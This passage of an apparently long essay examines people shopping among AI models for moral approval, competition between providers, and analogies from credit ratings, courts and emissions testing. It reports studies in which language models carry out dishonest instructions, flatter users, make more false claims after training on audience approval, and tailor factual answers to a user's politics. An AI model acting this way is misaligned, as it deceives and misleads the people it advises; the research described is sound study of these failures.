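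Selfish advice can be at least as influential as altruistic advice. Landes and colleagues found that selfish advice changed people's answers by an average of 22 points on a 100-point scale, and altruistic advice by 15. Estimates from another of Wolff's studies, which used 20 everyday dilemmas, imply that a typical participant chose the selfish option 37 percent of the time without advice, 49 percent after selfish advice from an AI and 31 percent after altruistic advice from one. Selfish advice may have had more effect because most people already favoured the unselfish option, so there was more room to change their minds.

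In the same study, receiving advice did not significantly affect how responsible people felt for their decision. This counts against the idea that people follow advice to escape responsibility. But the evidence is limited because the analysis was exploratory and the dilemmas were hypothetical, so participants had little to feel guilty about.

Advice may work better as an excuse with other people. In experiments published in 2019, Coffman and Gotthard-Real found that observers were more lenient about a selfish act if someone had advised it. If the argument about control is right, observers should become less lenient when they learn that the person asked several advisers and ignored the ones who objected. An experiment could test this by showing some observers only the approval and others the whole search.

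People can also distance themselves from a dishonest act by having a machine carry it out. In experiments that Köbis and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, people earned more money by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than a fifth were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine and only had to set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. This let them profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. In further tests, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

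These participants delegated an act, while a person who shops for a moral answer delegates the judgment about it. Both can get what they want without asking for it openly. A participant asks for profit rather than false reports, and a shopper asks a permissive model an open question rather than asking for approval. Both know roughly what their choice will produce, so this vagueness does not reduce their responsibility. When AI models work as agents, a person can delegate both the act and the judgment with one choice. A manager who gives a questionable task to the model least likely to object gets apparent approval and has the work done too.

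### When asking several models improves judgment

Asking several models can also improve a person's judgment. Answers from models with different values are likely to include different objections, and a user who asks only one model may miss the most important one. Terwiesch, who helped compare AI advice with that of the New York Times ethics columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah, told Scientific American that even a single model can offer several ethical perspectives by taking on different personas.

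Experiments support part of this case. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who met with disapproval were more willing to make up with the other person, so an objection can help even if the user did not want to hear it. In another of Wolff's studies, participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, participants relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, rather than on who gave it.

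Shoppers may read more objections than other users. In the earlier example of five independent advisers, a shopper reads an average of almost two objections before stopping, compared with 0.7 for a person who asks one model. But shoppers who already know which model will approve read no objections.

Objections do not always help, and one based on values the user rejects may make the user more determined. Evidence that suggests this comes from *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same facts, but one appealed to values that favoured cutting spending and another to values that favoured raising it. On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot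 that favoured cuts, and more than half of the liberals who talked to the one that favoured increases, became more committed to their original view. The study was small and exploratory and covered one political issue, and people may be less stubborn about a quarrel with a friend.

Whether comparing models improves a person's judgment therefore depends on how they use the answers. Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser (believing something because the adviser said it) from weighing the adviser's reasons for oneself. Shoppers defer, but only to the adviser who agrees with them. People who weigh reasons can learn from a model they distrust, and they keep inquiring after a model approves if an earlier objection still seems right.

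The designer could check which of these they were doing by crossing out the verdicts in all three answers and reading only the reasons. If billing ten hours for eight hours' work no longer seems fair, the designer was relying on the approval. This test can fail because people who have followed some advice may find its reasons more convincing than they are. The designer would find it harder to fool themselves if they tried to explain what was wrong with the other two models' objections. The third model's reason, that the client got good value, does not answer the objection that the bill charges for two hours the designer never worked.

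## Whether competition makes AI models more permissive

The freelance designer who wanted to bill ten hours for eight hours' work took the AI models as they were and moved between them. The models may change too. If users keep leaving strict models for lenient ones, the companies behind the strict ones have a reason to relax them. A race to the permissive is a process in which advisers competing for users relax their standards in turn. The argument that AI companies will end up in one has four premises:

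1. Users reward approval by returning to models that permit what they want to do.
2. Providers (the companies that offer the models) notice which answers bring users back.
3. Relaxing a model costs a provider little.
4. No common floor, such as a law or an industry standard, limits how far providers can go.

If all four conditions hold, a provider that keeps its standards loses users to one that loosens them, even if no provider wants permissive models. Credit rating agencies, courts and vehicle inspectors have long competed for the people they judge, and researchers have studied what happened to their standards.

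### Shopping for credit ratings

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay them. Tom McGuire, a former chief of the rating agency Moody's, said that a bank unhappy with its rating could "try its luck with a competitor like S&P". *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes him and models the practice. Every agency in the model gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, but the issuer sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable. For simple assets the agencies nearly agree, so shopping gains the issuer little. For complex assets they differ more, and the published ratings become too high even though no agency has relaxed its standards.

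Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition among rating agencies would increase the bias in ratings. If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, going from two agencies to three increases the bias by half.

AI models can disagree about disputed moral questions, much as credit rating agencies can disagree about complex assets. As more models become available, people who shop among them can get permission more often even if every provider keeps its standards. A rise in the number of permissions people obtain would therefore not prove that providers were loosening their standards to compete. Researchers would have to check whether the answers of particular models had changed.

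Bond ratings offer some evidence of such a change. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that the two older agencies' ratings rose as competition from Fitch increased. The ratings also matched the bonds' market yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. This loss of accuracy matters more than the rise, because investors could have corrected for a uniform increase by subtracting it.

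Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this finding in 2015. They suggested that Fitch's market share differed between industries for reasons that also affected ratings. Once they controlled for this, they found no relation between its market share and the level of ratings.

### Judges who wanted patent cases

The evidence is clearer that some American courts changed their practices to attract cases. Until recently, the owner of a US patent could sue in almost any federal district, because most accused companies sold their products nationwide. The Eastern District of Texas has no major city or technology firm, and in 2003 it was not among the ten busiest districts for patent cases. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) reports that the district received 28 percent of new patent suits in 2014 and 44 percent in the first half of 2015. T. John Ward, the judge who built up this caseload, said, "When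 I came to the bench, I sought out patent cases."

Part of the growth comes from a change in how owners filed suits. Until September 2011, they could sue many unrelated companies in one suit, so the number of suits understated the district's popularity. In 2010 the district had only 10 percent of the suits but 25 percent of the defendants. After Congress banned these combined suits, owners sued each company separately, and the district's share of suits rose.

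The judges attracted patent owners mainly through procedure. Patent owners won more than 60 percent of trials but only 29 percent of summary judgments, which are rulings that decide a case without a trial. Between 2000 and mid-2015, the Eastern District decided 0.8 percent of its patent cases by summary judgment, compared with 3.7 percent in the rest of the country. Owners could also predict who would hear their case, because they picked the division from a drop-down menu when they filed, and each division sent most of its patent suits to one or two judges.

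Texan judges made patent litigants ask permission before requesting summary judgment but did not require this in other cases, which suggests that they were not simply acting on a belief in jury trials. Klerman and Reilly think the judges wanted prestige and business for the local economy. Higher courts seldom overturn procedural decisions of this kind, so they did little to stop the judges.

Such a competition can matter even if only a few judges join in, because plaintiffs will find them. *Forum Crowding* describes Alan Albright, a judge in another part of Texas who had more than 800 patent cases in 2021, nearly a quarter of all those filed in the country. Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) note that judges have also competed for cases in fields such as bankruptcy and antitrust. Similarly, one very permissive AI model could serve a large share of the people shopping for permission, even if every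 other provider kept its standards.

Klerman and Reilly object to competition between courts when one side chooses the court alone, as patent owners did, but not when both sides choose together. Two companies signing a contract can agree in advance where to settle disputes, and neither will accept a court that favours the other. New York has attracted many large commercial contracts this way, by offering expert judges and efficient procedures. A person who asks an AI model about a quarrel usually chooses the model alone, as the patent owners chose their court. Two business partners who agreed on a model before any quarrel arose would have a reason to pick a fair one.

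### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. Because the state fixes the price of the test, garages can compete for customers by passing cars that should fail, but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at facilities with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year.

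| Tests | Change in pass rate with each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| All cars | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.07 points |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 points |

The overall effect is small. About 7 percent of cars fail, so one more rival leads garages to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should fail. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. If the rate is roughly similar at these garages, their nearest rivals account for only a small part of the cheating.

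The differences between the rows are strong evidence that competition causes this leniency. The testing rules explain why the effect disappears for cars built after 2000. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's onboard computer, but this also resets some of its self-checks. The test accepted two unfinished checks on older cars and only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. If cars in crowded areas were cleaner in ways the researchers could not measure, that would not explain the difference between older and newer cars. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, also did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby.

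Customers rewarded garages for passing their cars, as the first premise of the race argument requires. Owners whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and when they left, the garage lost their repair business too. Competition had no clear effect where customers were less likely to leave, as with luxury cars. New garages responded most strongly to rivals, probably because they had few regular customers and 40 percent of them closed within a year. The result for newer cars also supports the fourth premise, because limiting them to one unfinished check instead of two was enough to remove the effect of competition.

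Competition did not eliminate strict garages. Bennett and colleagues ranked garages by pass rate, and the strictest tenth included 10.9 percent of those that never had a close rival and 9.1 percent of those that did.

### When competition improves the rules

American companies can incorporate in any state, wherever they do business, and the states earn fees from them. Delaware has long attracted the most large companies. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former head of the US financial markets regulator, argued that this was the result of a race to the bottom. In his view, Delaware wrote rules that favoured managers over shareholders because managers choose where to incorporate.

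Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that such rules would end up hurting managers. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves, investors would offer less for the company's shares. The company would then struggle to raise money, and a rival could buy it cheaply and replace its managers. Managers therefore have a reason to choose a state whose rules investors trust. Easterbrook and Fischel later defended this view, and Bebchuk answered that states still have a reason to favour managers at shareholders' expense. Klerman and Reilly find it plausible that competition has improved company law, but they see no similar mechanism for lawsuits, because plaintiffs gain nothing by choosing a court that is fair to the other side.

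Cary and Winter disagreed about whether the harm from lax rules falls on the person who chose them. With moral advice, it sometimes does. A user who makes a reckless loan to a friend with their favourite model's approval may lose the money and trust the model less. But if the model approves of dismissing an employee without warning, the employee bears most of the harm and, unlike a shareholder, cannot respond by selling shares. Competition could therefore improve advice about users' own interests while worsening advice about how they treat other people.

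Thanassoulis (2022) gives another reason to doubt that competition always lowers standards. In his theoretical model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by serving a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. The model covers business in general, though misconduct in finance was the main motivation for it. AI providers are few and large, but some serve niches.

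### Whether users reward permissive AI

The evidence only partly supports the first premise. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that approved of their conduct. Drivers left garages that failed their cars, but researchers have not yet recorded users leaving a model because of an unwelcome moral verdict. Many users may be more like the owners of luxury cars, since most participants in the model-choice experiment went back to a model they had preferred earlier.

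Also, not all users who want approval want lenient verdicts. The woman who hoped to refuse her brother a loan wanted a strict verdict, while her brother would have wanted a lenient one. A provider can please both with an agreeable model that adapts its verdict to whoever is asking. Competition for approval should make models more agreeable, but not necessarily more permissive. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, three of the six models already went along with whichever side of a policy question the user favoured.

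Competition to make models more agreeable would also reduce shopping, because users who get the answer they want from the first model have no reason to ask a second. A fall in the number of people who compare models could therefore be a sign that competition has made models much more agreeable.

### Models trained to win an audience

Providers can easily learn which answers users like, because chat assistants let people rate replies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had weakened the part that kept sycophancy in check. The users who tried the update before its release had liked it. The episode supports the second premise, since users' approval changed the model without anyone deciding that it should flatter.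 But OpenAI also reversed the change once people complained, so it responded to more than approval of single replies.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested on a small scale what such training can do. They had two open models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal profiles, commented on the versions and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the comments.

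Afterwards, GPT-4o checked texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for false claims and other harmful content. These are the results for the second method, which won over the audience slightly more often on average:

| Model and task | Comparisons won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
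| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. Campaign statements became more populist. One candidate was described as a "defender of our Constitution" before training, and as opposing an "assault" on it by the "radical progressive left" after training.

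El and Zou emphasise relative changes, which can make small increases look large. They report that Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 percent with this method. If the model wrote one pitch per product, false pitches rose from about 9 to 13. Qwen also won hardly any more sales comparisons after training, so the increase in false claims was not a trade-off for better results. The effect on Qwen's social media posts was much larger, with false posts rising from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so winning an audience does not always require deception.

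Simulated people may not react as real ones do. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches but not for campaign statements or social media posts. Human participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

The experiment also differs from moral advice in that its models learned to persuade an audience about something else, whereas an adviser tells users about their own conduct. The models learned from choices between two drafts, and no rival company was involved. The most relevant result is that training on an audience's choices can make a model follow a standard less, even when the standard is still in its instructions. A provider could likewise tell its model to be honest about users' faults, train it on users' ratings, and end up with a model that seldom mentions those faults.

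### What loosening costs and who sells restraint

A provider can easily make a model more permissive, sometimes just by changing its system prompt. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and people with the right skills can alter them so that the model refuses less.

Damage to its reputation may harm a provider more than losing users who dislike its strictness. Suppose that 2 percent of a provider's users receive a moral verdict they dislike each month, and 11 percent of those users leave, about the same proportion as in the emissions tests. The provider then loses about one user in 450 each month because of its strictness. If a more permissive model caused a scandal that drove away a larger share, relaxing it would have been a mistake. The calculation changes if just a few awkward questions determine which model a person uses for everything else, or if no scandal follows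 because nobody outside the conversation sees the advice.

Laws and providers' safety rules set minimum restrictions on help with serious crimes, but they hardly affect advice about white lies or family quarrels. The main limit on that advice is a provider's own standards.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. The framework covers severe risks such as biological weapons, not moral advice, but it shows that a provider can plan for the situation the race argument describes.

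It is harder to find a provider that relaxed its model's moral advice because a rival had done so. Providers change many things at once when they release a new model and seldom explain each change. Researchers could test whether competition makes models more permissive by giving every new version the same moral dilemmas. If it does, the strictest models should move towards the most lenient soon after the lenient ones gain users. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 were still far apart in the tests of models as agents, so competition had not closed the gap between them. A single comparison cannot show whether that gap is shrinking.

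Some providers use restraint to attract users, much as Thanassoulis's model would predict. Anthropic publishes its strict honesty standards for Claude. Dubai's religious affairs department limits its chatbot to a fixed set of questions, which makes it less useful to someone shopping for an answer but easier for a believer to trust. Businesses that build products on a model may also prefer a cautious one, because they are responsible to their own customers for what it says.

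A reputation for restraint protects standards only if users can check whether it is accurate. Gab's claims about Arya, for example, did not reliably predict the model's political answers. A provider could likewise advertise strict morals but give users agreeable answers, and most users would never compare enough answers to notice.

### How competition could help users

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions competition pulls advisers toward good advice, contrary to what the race argument assumes. In the paper's setup, a user must choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. Several AI providers know more, but each wants the user's choice to serve its own goals. Every provider commits in advance to a rule for how its model will converse, as a company does when it releases a model.

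The main condition is that the user's goals lie close to the convex hull of the providers' goals. The convex hull of a set of points is everything one can reach by taking weighted averages of them. For three points on a map, it is the triangle between them. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of action *a* when the facts are *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) be its value to provider *i*. The condition is that there are weights *wᵢ*, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

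*u*(*a*, *y*) − *ε* ≤ *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *wₖUₖ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* ≤ *u*(*a*, *y*) + *ε*

The number *ε* measures how far the best weighted average is from the user's goals, and it can be small even if no single provider is close to those goals. In Collina and colleagues' example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours both patients' recovery and one manufacturer's drugs. If every manufacturer has its own model, the biases cancel out in the average and *ε* is zero.

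They prove three results about equilibria, meaning situations in which no provider could do better for itself by changing only its own rule:

- Suppose a perfectly aligned model, one with exactly the user's goals, could teach the user which action is best. Then the user does nearly as well with the misaligned models, losing at most 2*ε*.
- Suppose the user reports their beliefs honestly to every model and usually, but not always, picks the action that seems best. The user still does nearly as well as someone who knew everything the models know, provided that what the user knows and what the models know overlap enough. The possible loss is larger than 2*ε* because it includes the user's own errors.
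- Suppose the user tries out all the models and then uses only the best one. The user again loses at most 2*ε* compared with a perfectly aligned model, whatever that model could have taught them.

The third result is closest to how people choose an assistant, and its proof is short. If an equilibrium left the user worse off than the result allows, any provider could win the user by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned model would follow. No provider switches in equilibrium, so none would gain by its own standards, and switching would not raise the weighted average of their goals. That average is always within *ε* of the user's goals, so switching could improve the user's outcome by at most 2*ε*. The result holds even if nobody knows the weights.

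Collina and colleagues tested whether such weighted averages exist for moral judgments. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset on a scale from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right), with instructions to answer as an everyday person with common sense. These ratings stood in for the user's. They then created 100 simulated advisers by having another model reword the instructions. With all 100 available, the best weighted average used only about 18 advisers and had a squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single adviser's. A simple average of all the advisers did poorly, so the result depends on which advisers get weight.

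The advisers in this test were variations of one model imitating another version of itself, which makes success more likely. The result was similar when the researchers based the advisers on six different outlooks, including a utilitarian's and a legal analyst's. In a separate test, combinations of nine language models also matched real individuals' opinion poll answers more closely than any single model did.

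Both tests measured average error, but the theorem's condition limits the error for every action and every set of facts. A weighted average can be close to the user's judgment on most scenarios and far off on the one that matters. The third result requires a good match only for outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or with a perfectly aligned model. That condition is easier to meet, but the tests on moral judgments did not measure it either.

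The researchers also simulated the third situation with up to six providers. The user's result was never worse than the theorem predicts and was often better. In most cases, adding a second provider was enough to improve the result significantly.

### What the user wants from the model

The theorem and the race argument can both be true, because the theorem only guarantees that competition serves the user's goals. Suppose the manager who wants to dismiss an employee cares about saving money but not about the employee. A perfectly aligned model, in Collina and colleagues' sense, would help the manager dismiss the employee as cheaply as possible. Under the theorem's conditions, competition gives the manager nearly the same help.

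Suppose one provider shares the manager's goal but also cares about the employee, and a second shares only the manager's goal. The weighted average that puts all its weight on the second provider matches the manager's goals exactly, so *ε* is zero and the manager loses nothing. If both providers care about the employee, no weighted average removes that concern, and the guarantee becomes weaker. Under the theorem, moral restraint that all providers share counts as misalignment with the manager. The theorem also implies that one provider without this restraint can make the others' restraint ineffective. Al-Shatibi feared a similar effect when believers could follow whichever jurist was most lenient.

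A user who mainly wants to feel justified does not quite fit the theoretical model, which assigns value only to actions and facts, not to what an adviser says about them. Treating "dismiss the employee with an AI model's approval" as a separate action would include such a user. If the manager values that action most, an AI model that approves serves the manager best.

Other users want to do what is right even when it is inconvenient. The theorem implies that competition would push providers to help them find out what that is. But it assumes that they use the models as well as possible and draw the correct conclusions from the answers, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The assumption fails, for example, if a user remembers an approval but forgets the refusals that came before it.

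Even a sincere user who tries several models may find it hard to choose the best one. Users learn at once whether a model approved of their plan, but they may never learn whether it should have. As a result, they know which model is most agreeable but have only a vague idea of which gives the soundest advice. To avoid this, users could test the models on other people's disputes, in which they have no stake, and choose one before they have a question of their own.

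## Whether users' choices pull models and moral communities apart

Competition could make AI models' moral advice diverge without making it more permissive overall. Suppose religious users mostly choose one model and secular users another, and each provider trains its model on its own users' ratings. The first model might become stricter about assisted dying and more lenient about eating meat, while the second does the opposite. The two groups would then get increasingly different advice.

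Törnberg and colleagues call the political version of this process the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It has three links:

1. People with different politics choose different models.
2. Each model learns from its own users' feedback and moves towards their views.
3. The new differences make users even more likely to choose the model on their side.

The model-choice experiment, in which Republicans favoured Grok and Democrats favoured Claude, supports the first link. Törnberg and colleagues tested the second link themselves and simulated what would happen if all three held. They did not test whether people respond to the differences such training creates.

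### Training copies of a model on different audiences

The researchers made two copies of each of three open models. They trained each copy on how simulated users reacted to answers to 500 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. One copy's users were 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. Each simulated user preferred the available answer that was most popular with their party in the surveys. The copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each model.

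| Model | New questions on which the copies disagreed | The same, after gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |

Some of this disagreement may be random. Even copies trained on the same kind of audience would differ a little, and the main experiment included no such pair for comparison. The direction of the differences is better evidence that the audience matters. For every model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave the more Democratic answers on average in all five runs. If the audience made no difference, that would happen only one time in 32 for a given model.

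The training also affected topics that the feedback had not covered. When the researchers removed a whole area, such as foreign policy, from the training questions, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40 percent of the questions in that area. Mistral's political shift carried over mainly to economic policy and welfare. If moral views behave like this, users' ratings of advice about one issue could change a model's advice about another. But the effect may often be narrower. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), a model trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored slightly higher on that quality than one trained on conservatives' ratings, but the training had no effect on how toxic the models' answers were.

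Mixing the audiences nearly eliminated the disagreement. In a further test with a very small Qwen model, the researchers replaced increasing shares of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The copies disagreed on 31.9 percent of new questions when their audiences were separate, 16.9 percent when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8 percent when all of it did. Each copy still learned from its own random sample of that population, so 3.8 percent is roughly how much copies of this model differ by chance.

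Each of these figures comes from a single run. Two runs with the same settings but separate audiences gave 26.9 and 31.9 percent, so a difference of a few points means little, but the fall to 3.8 percent is much larger than the gap between those two runs.

### When small differences grow

To find out what happens over many rounds, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 to 1. The users' views never change and cluster around −0.4 and 0.4, while the models start close to the centre. In each of 100 rounds, every user picks a model, usually one with similar politics, and each model then moves according to

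new *z* = *z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*

Here *z* is the model's position and *f* is the average feedback from its users. The number *η* sets how strongly feedback moves the model, and *λ* sets how strongly its provider pulls it back to the centre.

At the standard settings, small random differences between the models grew. The models mostly kept their original order, so these early differences largely determined where each one ended up. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models but kept users' choices the same, most of the separation disappeared. Sorting therefore separates the models only if each one learns from its own audience.

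The differences don't always grow. The simulations show that the outcome depends on *α*, the strength of users' response to a model's politics, and a rough calculation from the equations shows why. While the models are still close together, a model slightly to one side of the centre attracts an audience whose average position is about 0.41*α* times as far out. (The 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre.) The differences grow if

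0.41*α* > 1 + *λ*/*η*

At the standard settings of *η* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.01, the market drifts apart only if *α* is above about 2.9. The model-choice experiment is compatible with values from about 1 to 4, so the evidence fits either outcome. Users' habit of returning to the same model can make a borderline market more likely to drift apart.

### How far this applies to real models

The 90/10 audiences were deliberately extreme. The model-choice experiment suggests audiences closer to 60/40, whose average position in the simulation is only a quarter as far from the centre. The simulated users also choose only by politics and habit, while real users care about price and quality too.

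It is also unclear how much providers learn from their own users. OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update shows that user ratings can change a model. But according to Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, OpenAI later said it would rely less on short-term feedback.

A model's answers can also shift because its owner wants them to. Brookings reports that in July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings found that Grok had moved noticeably to the right on one of two political tests, while the other mainstream chatbots had not. It considered fine-tuning by Grok's maker the most likely cause.

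The largest gap in the evidence is that these experiments used political opinions instead of moral verdicts. Democrats and Republicans disagree about immigration but may judge a quarrel between sisters similarly. If so, separate audiences would teach their models nearly the same thing on such questions.

People who shop for moral answers could create a different kind of split. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied services that adapt to their current users while users move to whichever service suits them best. They proved that in every stable outcome, meaning one the market returns to after a small disturbance, each group uses a single service. The groups can be types of task as well as types of people. Suppose users take a question to Grok when they want permission and to Claude when they want an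 honest objection. If both models learn from these users, Grok may become more permissive and Claude stricter. That would also make shopping easier, because users could better predict each model's answer.

Dean and colleagues show that more services can serve users better. For example, if half of users want an answer of 0 and half want 1, one service can do no better than 0.5, while two can satisfy everyone. But this counts any answer users want as a good one, which is a poor standard for moral advice.

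Specialised models may also serve outsiders badly. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, studied users who go to a favourite platform at least half the time, whatever its quality. They proved that in some such markets a model can suit its own users perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even though a single model could serve everyone well. The model gets no data from the people it serves badly, so it cannot learn to help them. A model used only by one religious community might likewise become a poor adviser for a member who has begun to doubt. Narang and colleagues propose that models also learn from one another's answers, which works if enough of the other models are good.

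So far, leading models seem to have fairly similar values. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. When they had to choose among actions based on different moral concerns, nearly all favoured care and fairness and seldom chose loyalty or sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between providers in how much weight their models give these concerns, but calls its results preliminary. Most of the models it tested also gave more weight than the average American to the concerns that liberals emphasise.

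### One model that answers each user differently

People could also drift apart while using the same model if it adapts its answers to each of them. Törnberg and colleagues trained a single copy of each model on feedback from Democrats and Republicans, with the user's party named in every example. Mistral then gave the two groups different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4 percent. In the earlier test with separate audiences, Qwen's copies had moved furthest apart and Mistral's least. A model that adapts to individuals may therefore be less likely to move towards one side, but each model had only one training run in this test.

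Chatbots can adapt even when users don't state their politics. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play five characters, from far left to far right, who argued with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the character's opinion in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, according to the abstract. That range may overstate how much they flattered users, because some opinions were mild, such as the view that people have a right to question official medical claims.

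The characters' politics also affected factual answers. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT clearly said no to the far-right character 60 to 70 percent of the time, but to centrists and liberals more than 85 percent of the time. Its answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good didn't adapt this way.

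Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, because real users express their politics less clearly than the characters did. They found a weaker form of the same behaviour in records of real conversations, where ChatGPT tended to adopt users' partisan vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker". Longer use may make models more agreeable. In a two-week study at Penn State with 38 participants, four of five models were more agreeable when given the context of earlier conversation.

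The closest evidence on moral questions comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked for a view and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on every side, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Grok moved towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude gave strongly conservative users a direct answer 35 percent of the time, without adopting their views, and almost never gave one to anyone else. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate could therefore both have found support in GPT without looking for a model that agreed with them.

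On Nazism and climate change, five of the six systems took the same position whoever was asking. Tailoring may therefore divide people less on questions that society largely considers settled.

### What people would lose

Some moral questions need a joint answer. Suppose two sisters inherit a house that their mother had promised to sell cheaply to her tenant, and they must agree on what to do with it. Each asks a different model and gets a confident answer. One model gives great weight to promises and advises honouring their mother's. The other weighs results and advises selling at the market price and spending the money on a sick relative's care.

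Political philosophers call the defence of shared decisions by reasons that others could accept public justification. An argument against separate moral advisers starts from this idea:

1. People who must live with a common decision owe one another reasons that the others could accept.
2. To find such reasons, they need some shared moral standards, or at least need to know where they disagree.
3. They learn where they disagree by encountering views they do not hold.
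4. An adviser that matches one community or one user makes such encounters rarer.
5. So people with such advisers become less able to justify their decisions to one another.

The second step does not require shared standards. The Sunni schools of law disagreed for centuries, but their jurists knew one another's rulings well enough to recommend prayers that more than one school would accept. The sisters could manage with models that disagree, as long as each model explains why a reasonable person might decide differently. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly proposes that a model should not simply agree when a user makes a contested moral claim, and that if it changes its view, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for good reasons or to please them.

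Giving both sisters the same model might not help either. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports that models match human judgments well on dilemmas where most people agree, but fail to reflect the range of views where people disagree. Van Nuenen worries that such averaged advice could gradually erode moral diversity. The sisters might agree sooner only because neither had heard the best case for the other side.

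### The case for plural advisers

People who favor having AI advisers with different values fear that one company's values could otherwise prevail everywhere. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that because people disagree about which norms are right, no moral theory can settle which ones to build into AI. Whoever chooses those norms may therefore gain illegitimate authority over others. Combining all users' feedback does not avoid this problem because, as Törnberg and colleagues point out, somebody must still decide whose preferences count. Training on the majority's ratings could remove a minority's views from every model.

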